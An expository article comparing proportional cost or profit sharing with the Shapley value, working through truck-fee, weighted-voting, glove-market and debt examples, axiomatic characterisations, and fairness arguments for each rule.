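# Dividing a Coalition's Costs or Gains: Proportional Shares and the Shapley Value

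## What are the two rules, and how do they divide the same amount?

Cost sharing and profit sharing are the problems of dividing a bill or a payment among parties who acted together, such as towns that build a single reservoir or firms that win a contract jointly. A common method is to divide the amount in proportion to some measure of size, such as population, use or money invested. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) listed this among the methods that water planners used most.

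The other rule, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another. It sets each member's share at the average amount that member adds to the joint cost or gain on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. Size plays no direct part, so two members of quite different sizes can have the same share.

### Coalitional games

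Both rules apply to a coalitional game, which consists of a set of members, N, and a characteristic function that assigns a number to every subset of N. The number is written v(S) for what the subset S would earn on its own, or c(S) for what it would pay. The empty set earns and pays nothing. A single member's number is its stand-alone worth or stand-alone cost. The amount to divide is v(N) or c(N).

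Young and colleagues built such a function for three hypothetical municipalities that need water. For each subset, they took the cheapest way of supplying its members, whether from one joint plant or separate ones, regardless of how the remaining towns got their water. Three separate plants would cost $12.2 million a year, and one plant for all three towns would cost $10.6 million. Two of the towns lie on either side of the third, and a plant for just those two would save them nothing. Their cost as a pair is therefore the sum of their separate costs, $8.0 million, which nobody could work out from the towns' populations alone.

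Giving each subset S a single number, v(S), is a simplification that holds only under certain conditions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took v(S) to be what the members of S can win no matter what everyone else does. He assumed that members measure gains on a common scale and can pass them freely to one another, as they can with money. He also assumed that outsiders could carry out their worst threats against S with almost no loss to themselves. Otherwise v(S) would be too low, since it would allow for harm that outsiders are unlikely to inflict. Saad, Han and colleagues (2009), in *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks*, add that the worth of S must depend only on who belongs to S, not on how the outsiders group themselves. For example, two firms that merge may earn more or less depending on whether their rivals also merge,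 so a function of S alone cannot describe what they will earn.

A member's size (or weight) is a number assigned to the member before the division, such as seats, stake or volume. A member's marginal contribution to a group is the change in the group's gain or cost when that member joins. If member i joins group S, the marginal contribution is v(S with i) − v(S).

The shares must add up to the whole amount, v(N) or c(N). Many divisions do this, including some that would drive members away. The core is the set of divisions of the full amount under which no subset of members would do better by leaving together. For a gain, this means the shares of every subset S add up to at least v(S); for a cost, at most c(S).

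### The two formulas

Write wᵢ for the size of member i, and n for the number of members. Under the proportional rule,

share of i = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × v(N),

with c(N) in place of v(N) when the amount is a cost. Everybody pays, or receives, the same sum per unit of size.

The formula needs a measure of size, and the choice of measure affects the shares. Young and colleagues divided the $10.6 million among their three towns by population and got shares of $7.067 million, $2.827 million and $0.707 million. Dividing it by water use instead raised the largest town's share to $7.420 million and lowered the other two, because the largest town uses more water per person.

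Under the Shapley value,

share of i = the sum, over every subset S that does not contain i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here |S| is the number of members in S, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, so 3! is 6 (0! is defined as 1). The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first bracket is the weight on that contribution, which comes from counting the orders in which members can join.

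The n members can join in n! orders. In some of these orders, the members of a subset S, and nobody else, arrive before member i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! sequences, and the n − |S| − 1 members who come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. If all orders are equally likely, the probability that i finds exactly the members of S already there is therefore |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. In a group of three, a member arrives first with probability 1/3, finds both others present with probability 1/3, and finds one particular other member alone with probability 1/6.

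The shares always add up to v(N). In any one order, the total starts at zero and ends at v(N), and each member's contribution is the change in the total when that member joins. The contributions therefore sum to v(N) in every order, and so do their averages across orders. No actual group has to assemble in sequence. Shapley presented the random order as a convenient way to calculate the shares.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to measure what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player. Game theory rests on the assumption that players can put a number on every prospect they might face, and having to play another game is one such prospect. Shapley derived the number for it from three axioms that only one formula satisfies. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, still describes the value as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player".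 Its use in cost sharing came later. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalled suggesting in 1962 that a firm could read Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions and use them to assign joint costs and set internal prices.

### A shared fee

Suppose three members, A, B and C, want to hire a truck to send 3, 2 and 1 pallets respectively. Each member's size is its number of pallets. Any group that hires the truck pays a fixed fee of 60 plus 10 per pallet. Alone, A would pay 90, B 80 and C 70. A and B together would pay 110, A and C 100, and B and C 90. All three together would pay 120.

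The proportional rule divides 120 by six pallets and charges 20 for each, so A pays 60, B pays 40 and C pays 20.

In the Shapley value calculation, the first member to join adds the whole fee plus the charge for its own pallets, while each later member adds only 10 per pallet.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 80 | 10 |
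| B, C, A | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Under the Shapley value, A pays 50, B pays 40 and C pays 30. Each member comes first in two of the six orders, so each pays a third of the fee, 20, plus the cost of its own pallets. The proportional rule also charges each member for its own pallets, but it splits the fee into 30, 20 and 10 instead of three equal parts. B pays 40 under both rules only because its size happens to be the average of the three.

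Three separate trucks would have cost the members 240, so sharing saves 120. The Shapley value divides this saving equally, with 40 for each member. Under the proportional rule, A saves 30, B saves 40 and C saves 50. C saves the most because it has the least to send, and so pays only 10 of the fee it would have paid in full on its own.

### A prize with a threshold

Now suppose the same three members can win a prize of 60, which goes to any group with a total size of at least 4. A and B have a total size of 5, and A and C have 4, so either pair wins. B and C have only 3, so they win nothing. No member wins alone, and all three together also win 60.

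This is a weighted voting game, in which a subset wins a fixed prize exactly when its total size reaches a quota. The name comes from voting bodies whose members cast different numbers of votes. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) gives the US Electoral College as an example, with the states as members, their electoral votes as sizes and 270 as the quota. The qualified majority rule of the Council of the European Union is more complicated, and *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) models it as a combination of three weighted voting games.

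The proportional rule gives A 30, B 20 and C 10, regardless of the threshold. Under the Shapley value, a member contributes 60 if its arrival raises the group from below 4 to 4 or more, and nothing otherwise. In each order of arrival, exactly one member contributes the 60.

| Joining order | Total size after each arrival | Who completes the winning group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 5, 6 | B |
| A, C, B | 3, 4, 6 | C |
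| B, A, C | 2, 5, 6 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 3, 6 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 4, 6 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, 6 | A |

A completes the winning group in four of the six orders, and B and C each complete it in one. The Shapley value therefore gives A 40, B 10 and C 10.

B gets the same amount as C, although it is twice the size. Its extra unit never makes a difference, because A can win with either of them, and the two of them fall short without A. A has half of the total size but gets more than half of the amount, because no group can win without it. The weights in the formula give the same result. A adds nothing to the empty group and 60 to B alone, to C alone and to the pair, so its share is 0 × 1/3 + 60 × 1/6 + 60 × 1/6 + 60 × 1/3 = 40.

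Shapley analysed this same game in 1967 as a market for gloves. One trader has a right glove and two traders have a left glove each; a pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. The Shapley value gives the owner of the right glove 0.667 of the dollar and the others 0.167 each, or 40, 10 and 10 of a prize of 60. Shapley remarked that under ordinary price competition, the surplus left glove would drive the price of left gloves to zero, and the owner of the right glove would keep everything. He read the two rivals' shares under the Shapley value as some credit for their bargaining power.

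A's share under the Shapley value depends on the quota. If the quota rises to 6, only the full group wins the prize. The last member to arrive always completes the group, and each member is last in a third of the orders, so the Shapley value gives each member 20. The proportional shares are still 30, 20 and 10.

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the value to voting in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In voting, it is called the Shapley–Shubik index. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) defines a member's index as the fraction of joining orders in which that member turns a losing group into a winning one. For A, B and C at a quota of 4, the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The index measures power over a decision, so using it to divide money requires the further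 assumption that winning yields something the members can share, such as the 60 here.

### What each calculation requires

Calculating proportional shares requires the members' sizes and a single total, while calculating Shapley shares requires the worth of every subset of members. *Axiomatizations of Game Theoretical Solutions for One-Output Cost Sharing Problems* (Sudhölter, 1998) gives a small example in which this difference determines the outcome.

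Two buyers order 9 and 16 units of a good, and y units cost 5√y to produce. Separately, the buyers would pay 15 and 20, but their joint order of 25 units costs 25. The proportional rule divides this cost in proportion to the units ordered, so the buyers pay 9 and 16. The Shapley value charges each buyer the average of what they add to the cost when they join first and when they join second. The smaller buyer adds 15 when first and 5 when second, and so pays 10. The larger buyer pays the other 15.

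Sudhölter then caps the cost at 1 per unit. The joint order still costs 25, and the proportional shares don't change. But the stand-alone costs drop to 9 and 16, so ordering together no longer saves anything, and the Shapley shares also become 9 and 16. The larger buyer now pays 16 instead of 15, even though no order has become more expensive, because its stand-alone cost fell by only 4 while the smaller buyer's fell by 6.

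A change in the players' sizes affects the Shapley value only if it changes the characteristic function. Suppose that B in the prize example shrinks from size 2 to size 1 while the quota stays at 4. A still wins with either partner, and B and C still lose without A, so the Shapley values remain 40, 10 and 10. Under the proportional rule, A's share rises by 6 to 36 and B and C now receive 12 each, even though A's size and every player's ability to win are unchanged.

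A group of three has seven subsets with at least one member, and a group of n has 2ⁿ − 1, so each new member roughly doubles the list. This is one reason the Shapley value is hard to compute exactly in general. The cost or worth of each subset can also be hard to find. In the truck example, two prices and three sizes determine every c(S), and in a voting body, the quota and the votes determine every v(S). But for a water project, somebody has to estimate, for every combination of towns, the cost of plants that no one intends to build, and the towns have to accept the estimates before they can accept the shares. Young and colleagues thought that crude measures such as population may persuade people better than more exact ones because their magnitudes are "less open to dispute".

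## What does each rule count as a contribution, and why might that be fair?

The proportional rule counts what a member puts in, such as pallets, votes or money. The Shapley value counts the difference a member makes to what groups can earn or must pay. These measures can differ greatly, since one partner may put in a lot that the others could have managed without, while another puts in very little that nobody can replace. Supporters of each rule have tried to settle the matter by stating axioms, general conditions that a fair division should meet, and proving that only their rule meets them all. Both sets of proofs are valid, so the disagreement is about which conditions a fair division should meet.

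### Shapley's axioms

Shapley's 1953 paper had three axioms. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, sets out the same content as four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two members get the same share if they are interchangeable, meaning that each would add the same amount to any group that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a member whose joining never changes the gain or cost of any group gets nothing and pays nothing.
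- Additivity: if the same members have two amounts to divide, each member's share of the combined amount is the sum of its separate shares. To combine two games, one adds together the two numbers for every subset.

In the truck example, these conditions allow only one division. Suppose the carrier sends four bills, one for the fixed fee of 60 and one for each member's pallets. Every group owes the same fixed fee, so the members are interchangeable on that bill, and by symmetry and efficiency each pays 20. On the bill for A's pallets, B and C are null players, because adding either of them to a group never changes the bill. A therefore pays all 30, and by the same reasoning B pays 20 and C pays 10 for their pallets. Additivity then requires the shares of the combined bill to be 50, 40 and 30. These are the Shapley shares, calculated without listing the joining orders.

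The same method works for every game. For any subset R and any amount, there is a game in which a group earns that amount if it contains all of R and nothing otherwise. Members outside R are null players and get nothing, while members of R are interchangeable and split the amount equally. Shapley noticed that every coalitional game is a sum of games like these, some with negative amounts. R's amount in this sum, often called its dividend, is v(R) minus the dividends of all the smaller subsets of R.

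In the prize example with a quota of 4, no member can win alone, so each has a dividend of zero. The pair A and B has a dividend of 60, as does the pair A and C, while the pair B and C has a dividend of zero. The full group earns 60, but its subsets already account for 120, so its own dividend is −60. It is negative because A can win with either partner, but there is only one prize. A gets half of the dividend from each of its pairs and a third of the full group's dividend, or 30 + 30 − 20 = 40. B and C get 30 − 20 = 10 each.

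Any rule that meets the four axioms has to produce these numbers, so at most one rule can meet them. The average over joining orders meets all four. A null player adds nothing in any order, interchangeable members add the same amounts on average, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

In *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value*, Dubey (2018) used this kind of decomposition to argue that the Shapley value is fair. He showed that one can represent any game as an assignment of costly facilities to players so that the equitable division of the total cost is "intuitively obvious", and that this division is the Shapley value. In the truck example, the truck is a facility that every group needs. An equal split of its fee may seem obvious to some people, but not to someone who thinks that three pallets give A more reason to pay for the truck than one pallet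 gives C.

### Departures and marginal contributions

Economists have long favoured paying people by their marginal contributions. Hart points out that the simple version of this idea fails because the payments do not add up to the total. If each member of the truck group pays only what it adds to the cost by joining last, the three pay 30, 20 and 10. That raises 60 towards a bill of 120 and leaves the fixed fee unpaid.

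Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell repaired the idea by giving every group a single number, its potential. Each member pays the amount by which the group's potential falls if that member leaves, and the payments in every group must add up to that group's cost. If the empty group's potential is set to zero, this requirement determines all the others. In the truck example, the potentials are 90, 80 and 70 for A, B and C alone, 140 for A and B, 130 for A and C, 120 for B and C, and 170 for all three. If A leaves the full group, the potential falls from 170 to 120, so A pays 50. By the same calculation, B pays 40 and C pays 30. In every game, the payments found this way equal the Shapley value.

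Myerson (1980), in *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules*, gave a different argument, based on what members owe one another. He modelled players who hold conferences, meetings where a particular set of players plans joint action, and called a rule fair if every conference benefits all its members equally. He based this on the common-sense idea, which he called the equal-gains principle, that two people who cooperate should gain equally compared with what they would have had otherwise. Myerson proved that such a rule always has balanced contributions: if i withdraws, j loses as much as i would lose if j withdrew. He also proved that only one rule has this property, and that it is the Shapley value when members can pass money freely among themselves.

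In the truck group, for example, A and C would each raise the other's Shapley share by 10 by leaving. If C leaves, A and B share a bill of 110, and A's share rises from 50 to 60. If A leaves, B and C share a bill of 90, and C's share rises from 30 to 40. Under the proportional rule, C's departure raises A's charge by 6, from 60 to 66, while A's departure raises C's by 10, from 20 to 30. A departure can also benefit another member. In the prize example, B and C are rivals for A's partnership, and if either leaves, the other's Shapley share rises from 10 to 30.

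Only one rule can balance every pair. A member on its own gets its stand-alone worth. In a pair, balance fixes the difference between the two shares and efficiency fixes their sum, which determines both. The shares in every pair then fix the differences between members' shares in a group of three, and so on up to the full group.

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) gives a third argument for the Shapley value, without using additivity or the null player condition. If a member's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as high in one game as in another, its share should be at least as high too. Young called this strong monotonicity and proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies it.

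Proportional division can reduce a firm's share even when the firm adds more to the coalition. Suppose two firms of equal size can earn 60 together, and that the second could earn all 60 alone while the first could earn nothing alone. The first firm adds nothing, but the proportional rule gives it 30. Now suppose the second firm can no longer earn anything alone, and the two can earn only 50 together. The first firm now adds 50 when it joins the second, but its proportional share falls from 30 to 25. Its Shapley share rises from 0 to 25.

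Young's proof relies on a weaker condition than strong monotonicity, namely that a member's share depends only on that member's own marginal contributions. Hart called it surprising that additivity follows from this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. A person who doubts that additivity has anything to do with fairness can therefore still arrive at the Shapley value from these three conditions.

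### The case for equal returns

The idea behind the proportional rule appears in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which holds that a distribution is just when people's shares are proportional to their merit, and that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. The sociologist George Homans called a similar rule for social exchange the equity principle, and the economist Reinhard Selten adopted the name in *The Equity Principle in Economic Behavior* (1978). In Selten's version, each person has a weight, and the division is equitable when share divided by weight is the same for everyone.

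Proportional shares are easy to justify when the contribution is money. If one partner invests 3,000 and another 1,000, each unit of money has contributed the same amount, and it would be odd for a unit to earn more because of who owned it. Proportional division therefore treats units as equals, while Shapley's symmetry treats members as equals. The two rules give the same result if each unit is a separate player. If six people each sent one pallet, they would be interchangeable, and the Shapley value would charge each of them 20. Adding up these charges for A's three pallets, B's two and C's one gives 60, 40 and 20, which are the proportional shares.

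A second argument for the proportional rule rests on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2018) describes a claim as roughly a reason, owed to the person herself, why she should have some of the good. Need, desert and promises are the usual examples. If a debtor owes £80 to Ann and £40 to Bob but has only £60 left, the proportional rule gives Ann £40 and Bob £20. Ann's £80 is the amount the debtor promised her, not a rough guide to how useful she was. The proportional rule seems best justified in cases like this, and the argument extends to partners who agreed in advance to share by stake.

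Economists have also derived the rule from axioms. Moulin (1987), in *Equal or Proportional Division of a Surplus, and Other Methods*, considered a joint venture in which the only known facts are what each member could earn alone and what all of them earn together. He imposed four conditions on the division of the surplus:

- How the members of a subset divide their part of the surplus depends only on the size of that part and on what each of them could earn alone.
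- No subset can gain by shifting stand-alone earnings among its own members.
- Each member's share varies linearly with the surplus.
- Dividing the surplus in instalments, with each instalment added to the members' earnings before the next, gives the same result as dividing it at once.

Any three of these conditions rule out every method except proportional division and equal division. Moulin's axioms don't decide between those two, so a supporter of proportionality still needs a separate reason to think that members who would earn more on their own are entitled to more of the surplus. *The Proportional Solution for Rights Problems* (Chun 1988) gives a set of axioms that only the proportional rule satisfies.

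Banker (1981) challenged the Shapley value in cost accounting. According to Besner's *Axiomatizations of the proportional Shapley value* (2017), Banker replaced additivity with a condition about what happens when one member splits into two. The only rule that met his conditions was division in proportion to stand-alone cost.

### Which of Shapley's axioms the proportional rule breaks

Division by size is efficient. It is also additive as long as the sizes stay the same, because each member then receives a fixed fraction of the total. It violates the other two axioms.

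In the prize example with a quota of 4, the proportional rule violates symmetry because it pays B twice as much as C, even though B changes the outcome no more often than C does.

If the quota rises to 5, C becomes a null player. A and B have a combined size of 5, so they win with or without C, and C cannot bring any losing group up to 5. The Shapley value gives A and B 30 each and C nothing. The proportional rule still gives them 30, 20 and 10, so C gets a sixth of the prize even though it cannot help any group win. B gets 10 less than under the Shapley value, even though no group can win without it.

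A supporter of the proportional rule has two replies. The first is that B and C are not equals, because B put in twice as much. Symmetry counts two members as equal if the characteristic function does not distinguish them, but that function includes only what groups earn or pay, not the money members risked or the hours they worked. This reply is weak when the sizes are committee seats, because the holder of a seat that cannot affect a vote gave up nothing for it, but much stronger when the sizes are sums of money the members have already spent.

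The other reply is that the members might commit themselves to a rule before anyone knows the quota. Suppose every quota from 1 to 6 is equally likely. In any joining order, the total size rises by 3 when A arrives, so A completes the winning group for three of the six possible quotas. B does so for two quotas and C for one. Averaged over the possible quotas, the Shapley shares are therefore 30, 20 and 10, the same as the proportional shares. Proportional division can be a reasonable agreement to make beforehand, even if it looks arbitrary once everyone knows the quota.

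### Proportional to what?

Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that democrats identify merit with free birth, oligarchs with wealth and aristocrats with excellence. The members of the truck group could similarly disagree about whether to measure contributions by pallets or stand-alone costs.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to pallets (3, 2, 1) | 60 | 40 | 20 |
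| Shapley value | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| In proportion to stand-alone cost (90, 80, 70) | 45 | 40 | 35 |

A is three times the size of C when measured in pallets, but less than a third larger when measured by stand-alone cost, because each member's stand-alone cost includes the whole fixed fee. The Shapley shares lie between the two proportional divisions. C would prefer to measure size in pallets, and A would prefer stand-alone cost. The rule "in proportion to size" does not settle which of them is right, and the choice changes C's share by 15, more than the gap between either proportional rule and the Shapley value.

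Stand-alone cost has the advantage of coming from the game itself. Interchangeable members have the same stand-alone cost and a null player's is zero, so this version of the rule satisfies symmetry and the null player condition, but it violates additivity. If the truck group divides the fee and the pallet charges as two separate bills, each in proportion to what members would pay alone on that bill, A, B and C pay 50, 40 and 30 in total. If it divides the combined bill, they pay 45, 40 and 35, so C pays 5 less with two bills.

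The measure also fails when no member can achieve anything alone. In the prize example, all three stand-alone worths are zero, so proportional shares are undefined.

Even where it works, division by stand-alone worth can fail to reflect who produced the gain. Van den Brink, Levínský and Zelený (2020), in *The Shapley value, the Proper Shapley value, and sharing rules for cooperative ventures*, give an example with three players who earn 1 each alone. Players 1 and 2 can earn an extra 6 by working together, and player 3 adds nothing beyond its own 1. Since all three earn the same alone, division by stand-alone worth splits the total of 9 equally, so player 3 gets 3, including 2 of the extra 6 that players 1 and 2 produced. The Shapley value gives the players 4, 4 and 1.

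In the same article, van den Brink and colleagues suggest choosing between equal and proportional division of a surplus by asking how easily players can manipulate their individual worths. If they can do so freely, the figures carry no information, and only an equal split makes sense. If misstating them is impossible or expensive, proportional division seems more appropriate. This is sensible advice about when to trust the figures, but it does not settle whether dividing by them is fair. A firm's audited profits may be accurate and still be a poor reason for giving it more of what the partnership earned.

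### Contributions that the proportional rule leaves out

According to Besner, Amer and co-authors (2007) objected that division by stand-alone worth applies to too few games, lacks additivity, is doubly discriminatory, and ignores most marginal contributions. The charge of double discrimination fits the formula, because a member with twice the stand-alone worth of another first gets back that larger worth and then also takes twice as much of the surplus.

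The objection about marginal contributions is the most serious of the four. For ten members, the rule uses only eleven of the 1,023 numbers that describe the game, namely the ten stand-alone worths and the total. Division by an outside measure of size uses only the total. Both leave out what pairs and larger groups short of the full coalition could do, which is where the gain came from in the example of van den Brink and colleagues.

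*Fair Division by Contribution* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about weights in its case for the Shapley value. In one example, an agency has $200,000 to spend on five research proposals, each of which can use at most $100,000. Per dollar, the proposals produce 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of social value. Funding in proportion to these figures would give the best proposal about $104,700, more than it can use. Funding only the top two would produce the most value, but the third proposal, at 3 units per dollar, would get nothing while the second, at 3.1, would get the full $100,000. The Shapley values of the second and third are close, at about 167,000 and 157,000 units out of a total of 1,310,000. Projects cannot pay each other afterwards, so Bei and colleagues look for the funding that comes nearest to the Shapley value. Their solution gives the five proposals about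 $61,900, $38,900, $37,800, $32,500 and $28,900, and guarantees each at least 72.2% of its Shapley value.

The example also gives supporters of proportionality a reply. The third, fourth and fifth proposals add nothing to the full set, because the best use of the money is to fund the other two. Their Shapley values come entirely from smaller sets in which one of the leading proposals is missing. Most marginal contributions likewise belong to groups that never formed and perhaps never would have, so somebody must estimate them. Supporters can reasonably say that a partner should be paid for the venture that actually took place. But that reply also undermines payment by stand-alone worth, since no member of a joint venture acted alone, so it supports only division by what members actually put in.

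### Is additivity a moral requirement?

Shapley's proof relies heavily on additivity, the axiom that looks least like a principle of fairness. Hart explains it with a lottery. If the members will play one of two games, each equally likely, then the value of the situation beforehand is the average of the values of the two games. This makes sense for Shapley's original purpose, which was to put a number on the prospect of playing, but it is less clear why additivity should matter to people dividing an actual bill.

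Accountants have a better reason to want additivity. As the two truck bills showed, it keeps the shares from depending on how the carrier itemises the charges. Banker objected that Shapley shares still depend on how the members are grouped, and gave an example in which merging two cost centres into one made a large difference to the allocation. His splitting condition protects members against such changes.

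Philosophers have argued over the same axiom as it applies to debts. Suppose that John, with £60, owes £80 to Ann and £40 to Bob, and that Jack, with £90, owes £40 to Ann and £80 to Bob. Under proportional division, Ann gets £40 from John and £30 from Jack, while Bob gets £20 from John and £60 from Jack. Ann ends up with £70 and Bob with £80, although each was owed £120 in total. Paseau and Saunders (2015) considered this a problem for theories of fairness in general, since two fair transactions together produced an unfair result.

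Wintein and Heilmann disagree. They point out that, among rules that use only claims, none is additive except the one that gives everybody nothing, so proportionality is no worse than its rivals in this respect. They also deny that the combined figures describe any real division problem. The Shapley value avoids the inconsistency only because it starts from different facts, namely what each creditor is sure to get after the debtor has paid the other in full. Ann is sure of £20 from John and £10 from Jack, while Bob is sure of nothing from John and £50 from Jack. The Shapley shares add up to £65 for Ann and £85 for Bob. This result is further from equality than the proportional one, but it counts as consistent because Bob's guaranteed amounts total £50 and Ann's only £30. Wintein and Heilmann conclude that additivity is not a property of fairness, and the example supports their conclusion.

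The Shapley value can be derived without additivity. Myerson and Young each did so, as did Basteck and Huettner (2023), who replaced additivity with two conditions that prevent coalitions from profiting by manipulating their worths. Someone who rejects the Shapley value therefore has to reject at least one assumption in each of these arguments too. A supporter of proportional division by size would most obviously reject symmetry, which Shapley, Young, and Basteck and Huettner all assume.

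### Fixed fees and small members

In the truck example, C sends one of the six pallets but pays a third of the fixed fee. Its Shapley share is 30 per pallet, compared with 20 for B and less than 17 for A. This seems to burden the smallest member, much as splitting a restaurant bill equally burdens someone who ordered only a salad.

But the same division looks generous to C if we compare savings with stand-alone costs. Each member saves 40 under the Shapley value, which is 57% of C's stand-alone cost but only 44% of A's. Dividing in proportion to stand-alone cost would save each member half of its stand-alone cost, and C would pay 35, or 5 more than under the Shapley value. So the objection holds only if pallets are the right measure. They may well be if the fee pays for something whose cost grows with use, such as wear on the truck, but then the fee is not fixed and the characteristic function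 is wrong.

In *Pure Bargaining Problems with a Coalition Structure*, Carreras and Owen (2016) consider only what each member would pay alone and what all would pay together. They recommend dividing the savings equally, so each member pays its stand-alone cost minus an equal share of the saving. They accept that the rule has an "egalitarian flavor". In their example, three consumers want connections to a supplier. Separate lines would cost 200 for the nearest consumer and 447 for each of the others, while a joint contract costs 966. The saving is 128, or about 43 each. Equal division helps the nearest consumer, the smallest member, which pays 157 instead of the 177 it would pay in proportion to stand-alone cost.

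### Contribution or bargaining position?

A harder problem is that the Shapley value counts the nearest consumer's power to block the joint contract as a contribution. Under that contract, the nearest consumer still has its own direct line, which still costs 200, and all of the saving comes from the trunk line that the other two share. If the supplier offered those two the same arrangement without the nearest consumer, they would save the 128 by themselves. The nearest consumer would then add exactly 200 to the cost of any group, and the Shapley value would charge it the full 200. It gets a third of the saving only because the supplier makes the offer to all three together, so the other two need its agreement to save anything.

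Shapley's market for gloves has the same feature. With one right glove and one left glove, each owner gets half of the dollar that a pair is worth. A second left glove raises the right glove owner's share to two thirds, and a third raises it to three quarters. The share grows because the right glove has become scarcer relative to left gloves. A theory that bases shares on effort or desert could not justify the increase, since the owner has not worked any harder and the glove is no better.

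Defenders can reply that a marginal contribution was never supposed to measure desert. Shapley described the value as an "unbiased measure" of a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition. Myerson interpreted his balance condition in terms of threats. A player may threaten to withdraw support from every conference, and under the fair rule any two players can hurt each other equally by doing so. This balance has some moral weight where cooperation is voluntary, because people who are free to leave have a reason to accept terms under which neither side is more vulnerable to the other. It has much less weight when a member is indispensable because of its location, or because it deliberately bought the only site for a reservoir.

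Size is also a poor measure of effort. A shareholder may have inherited the stake, and a town doesn't earn its population. The proportional rule rewards effort only if the members choose to base shares on it, for instance by counting hours worked, and they then need a way to observe it.

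## When do the two rules agree, and can they be combined?

The two rules are easiest to compare when a group's worth depends only on its total size. Then v(S) = u(x), where x is the combined size of the members of S and u is a function with u(0) = 0. The truck example has this form, with u(x) = 60 + 10x for x > 0, and so does the prize with a threshold. *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value* (2022) gives bankruptcy games as another example. It contrasts them with games about the cheapest network connecting a set of members, which can't be described with one number per member because they require a map of the possible links and their costs.

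### Linear and quadratic functions

If u(x) = ax + bx², where a and b are constants, the Shapley value and division by size agree for any number of members of any sizes. The square of the total size is the sum of each member's own square, wᵢ², plus a term 2wᵢwⱼ for every pair. A member alone earns awᵢ + bwᵢ², so all the extra worth from cooperation comes from the pair terms, 2bwᵢwⱼ. The Shapley value splits each of these equally between the two members of the pair. If W is the total size, member i gets

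awᵢ + bwᵢ² + bwᵢ × (W − wᵢ) = wᵢ × (a + bW).

Everybody gets a + bW per unit of size, as under the proportional rule.

Black holes are a physical example, because their entropy grows with the square of their mass. Two owners with 3 and 2 units of matter could make separate black holes with entropies of 9 and 4, or a single one with an entropy of 25. The owner with 3 units adds 9 if it joins first and 21 if it joins second, so the Shapley value credits it with the average, 15, and the other owner with 10, in proportion to mass. Participants in an online forum discussing this example used calculus to work out that, with two members, the two rules agree for every pair of sizes only if u has the form ax + bx².

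A proof without calculus starts from two members of sizes x and y. The Shapley value gives the first [u(x) + u(x + y) − u(y)]/2, and the proportional rule gives it x/(x + y) of u(x + y). These are equal when

u(x) − u(y) = (x − y)/(x + y) × u(x + y).

If the sizes are k and 1, with k at least 2, this becomes

u(k + 1) = (k + 1)/(k − 1) × [u(k) − u(1)].

The values u(1) and u(2) therefore determine u(3), which determines u(4), and so on. Some function of the form ax + bx² has the same values at 1 and 2 and obeys the same equation, so it equals u at every whole number. Repeating the argument in steps of a half, a quarter and so on gives the same function each time, because two different functions of this form cannot agree at every whole number. If u never falls as size increases, it must also equal ax + bx² between the steps. Sudhölter had already published this result for cost functions in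 1998, with a proof he credited to A. Sobolev.

The rules can also agree at one total without agreeing at others. Suppose a carrier with no fixed fee charges 30 for the first pallet, 20 for each of the next four and 10 for the sixth. Members with 3, 2 and 1 pallets then pay 60, 40 and 20 under both rules, although the prices do not follow a quadratic function. Sudhölter found that the rules agree exactly when, for every group, the difference between what it would pay on its own and its proportional part of the full bill is the same as the difference for everyone outside it. Here a single pallet alone costs 30, 10 more than its proportional part, and the other five cost 110, also 10 more than theirs.

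Under Sudhölter's condition, the Shapley value equals the proportional share because each joining order can be paired with its reverse. When a member joins, it adds its proportional share plus any change in the gap between the group's cost or gain and the group's proportional part. In the reverse order, the member joins the people who originally came after it, and the gap changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Averaging the two orders cancels these changes and leaves the proportional share.

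### Cubes and other powers

With u(x) = x³ and members of sizes 2 and 1, the total is 27. The larger member adds 8 when it joins first and 26 when it joins second, so its Shapley share is the average, 17. The smaller member adds 1 when first and 19 when second, so its share is 10. The proportional shares are 18 and 9.

The two rules differ in how they split the shared terms in the expansion of (x + y)³, which are 3x²y and 3xy², or 12 and 6 here. The Shapley value splits both terms equally, so each member gets 9. The proportional rule in effect gives a member two thirds of a term in which its size appears twice and one third of a term in which it appears once, so the larger member gets 8 + 2 = 10 and the smaller gets 4 + 4 = 8. In a quadratic function, each member's size appears once in every shared term, so both rules split the terms equally.

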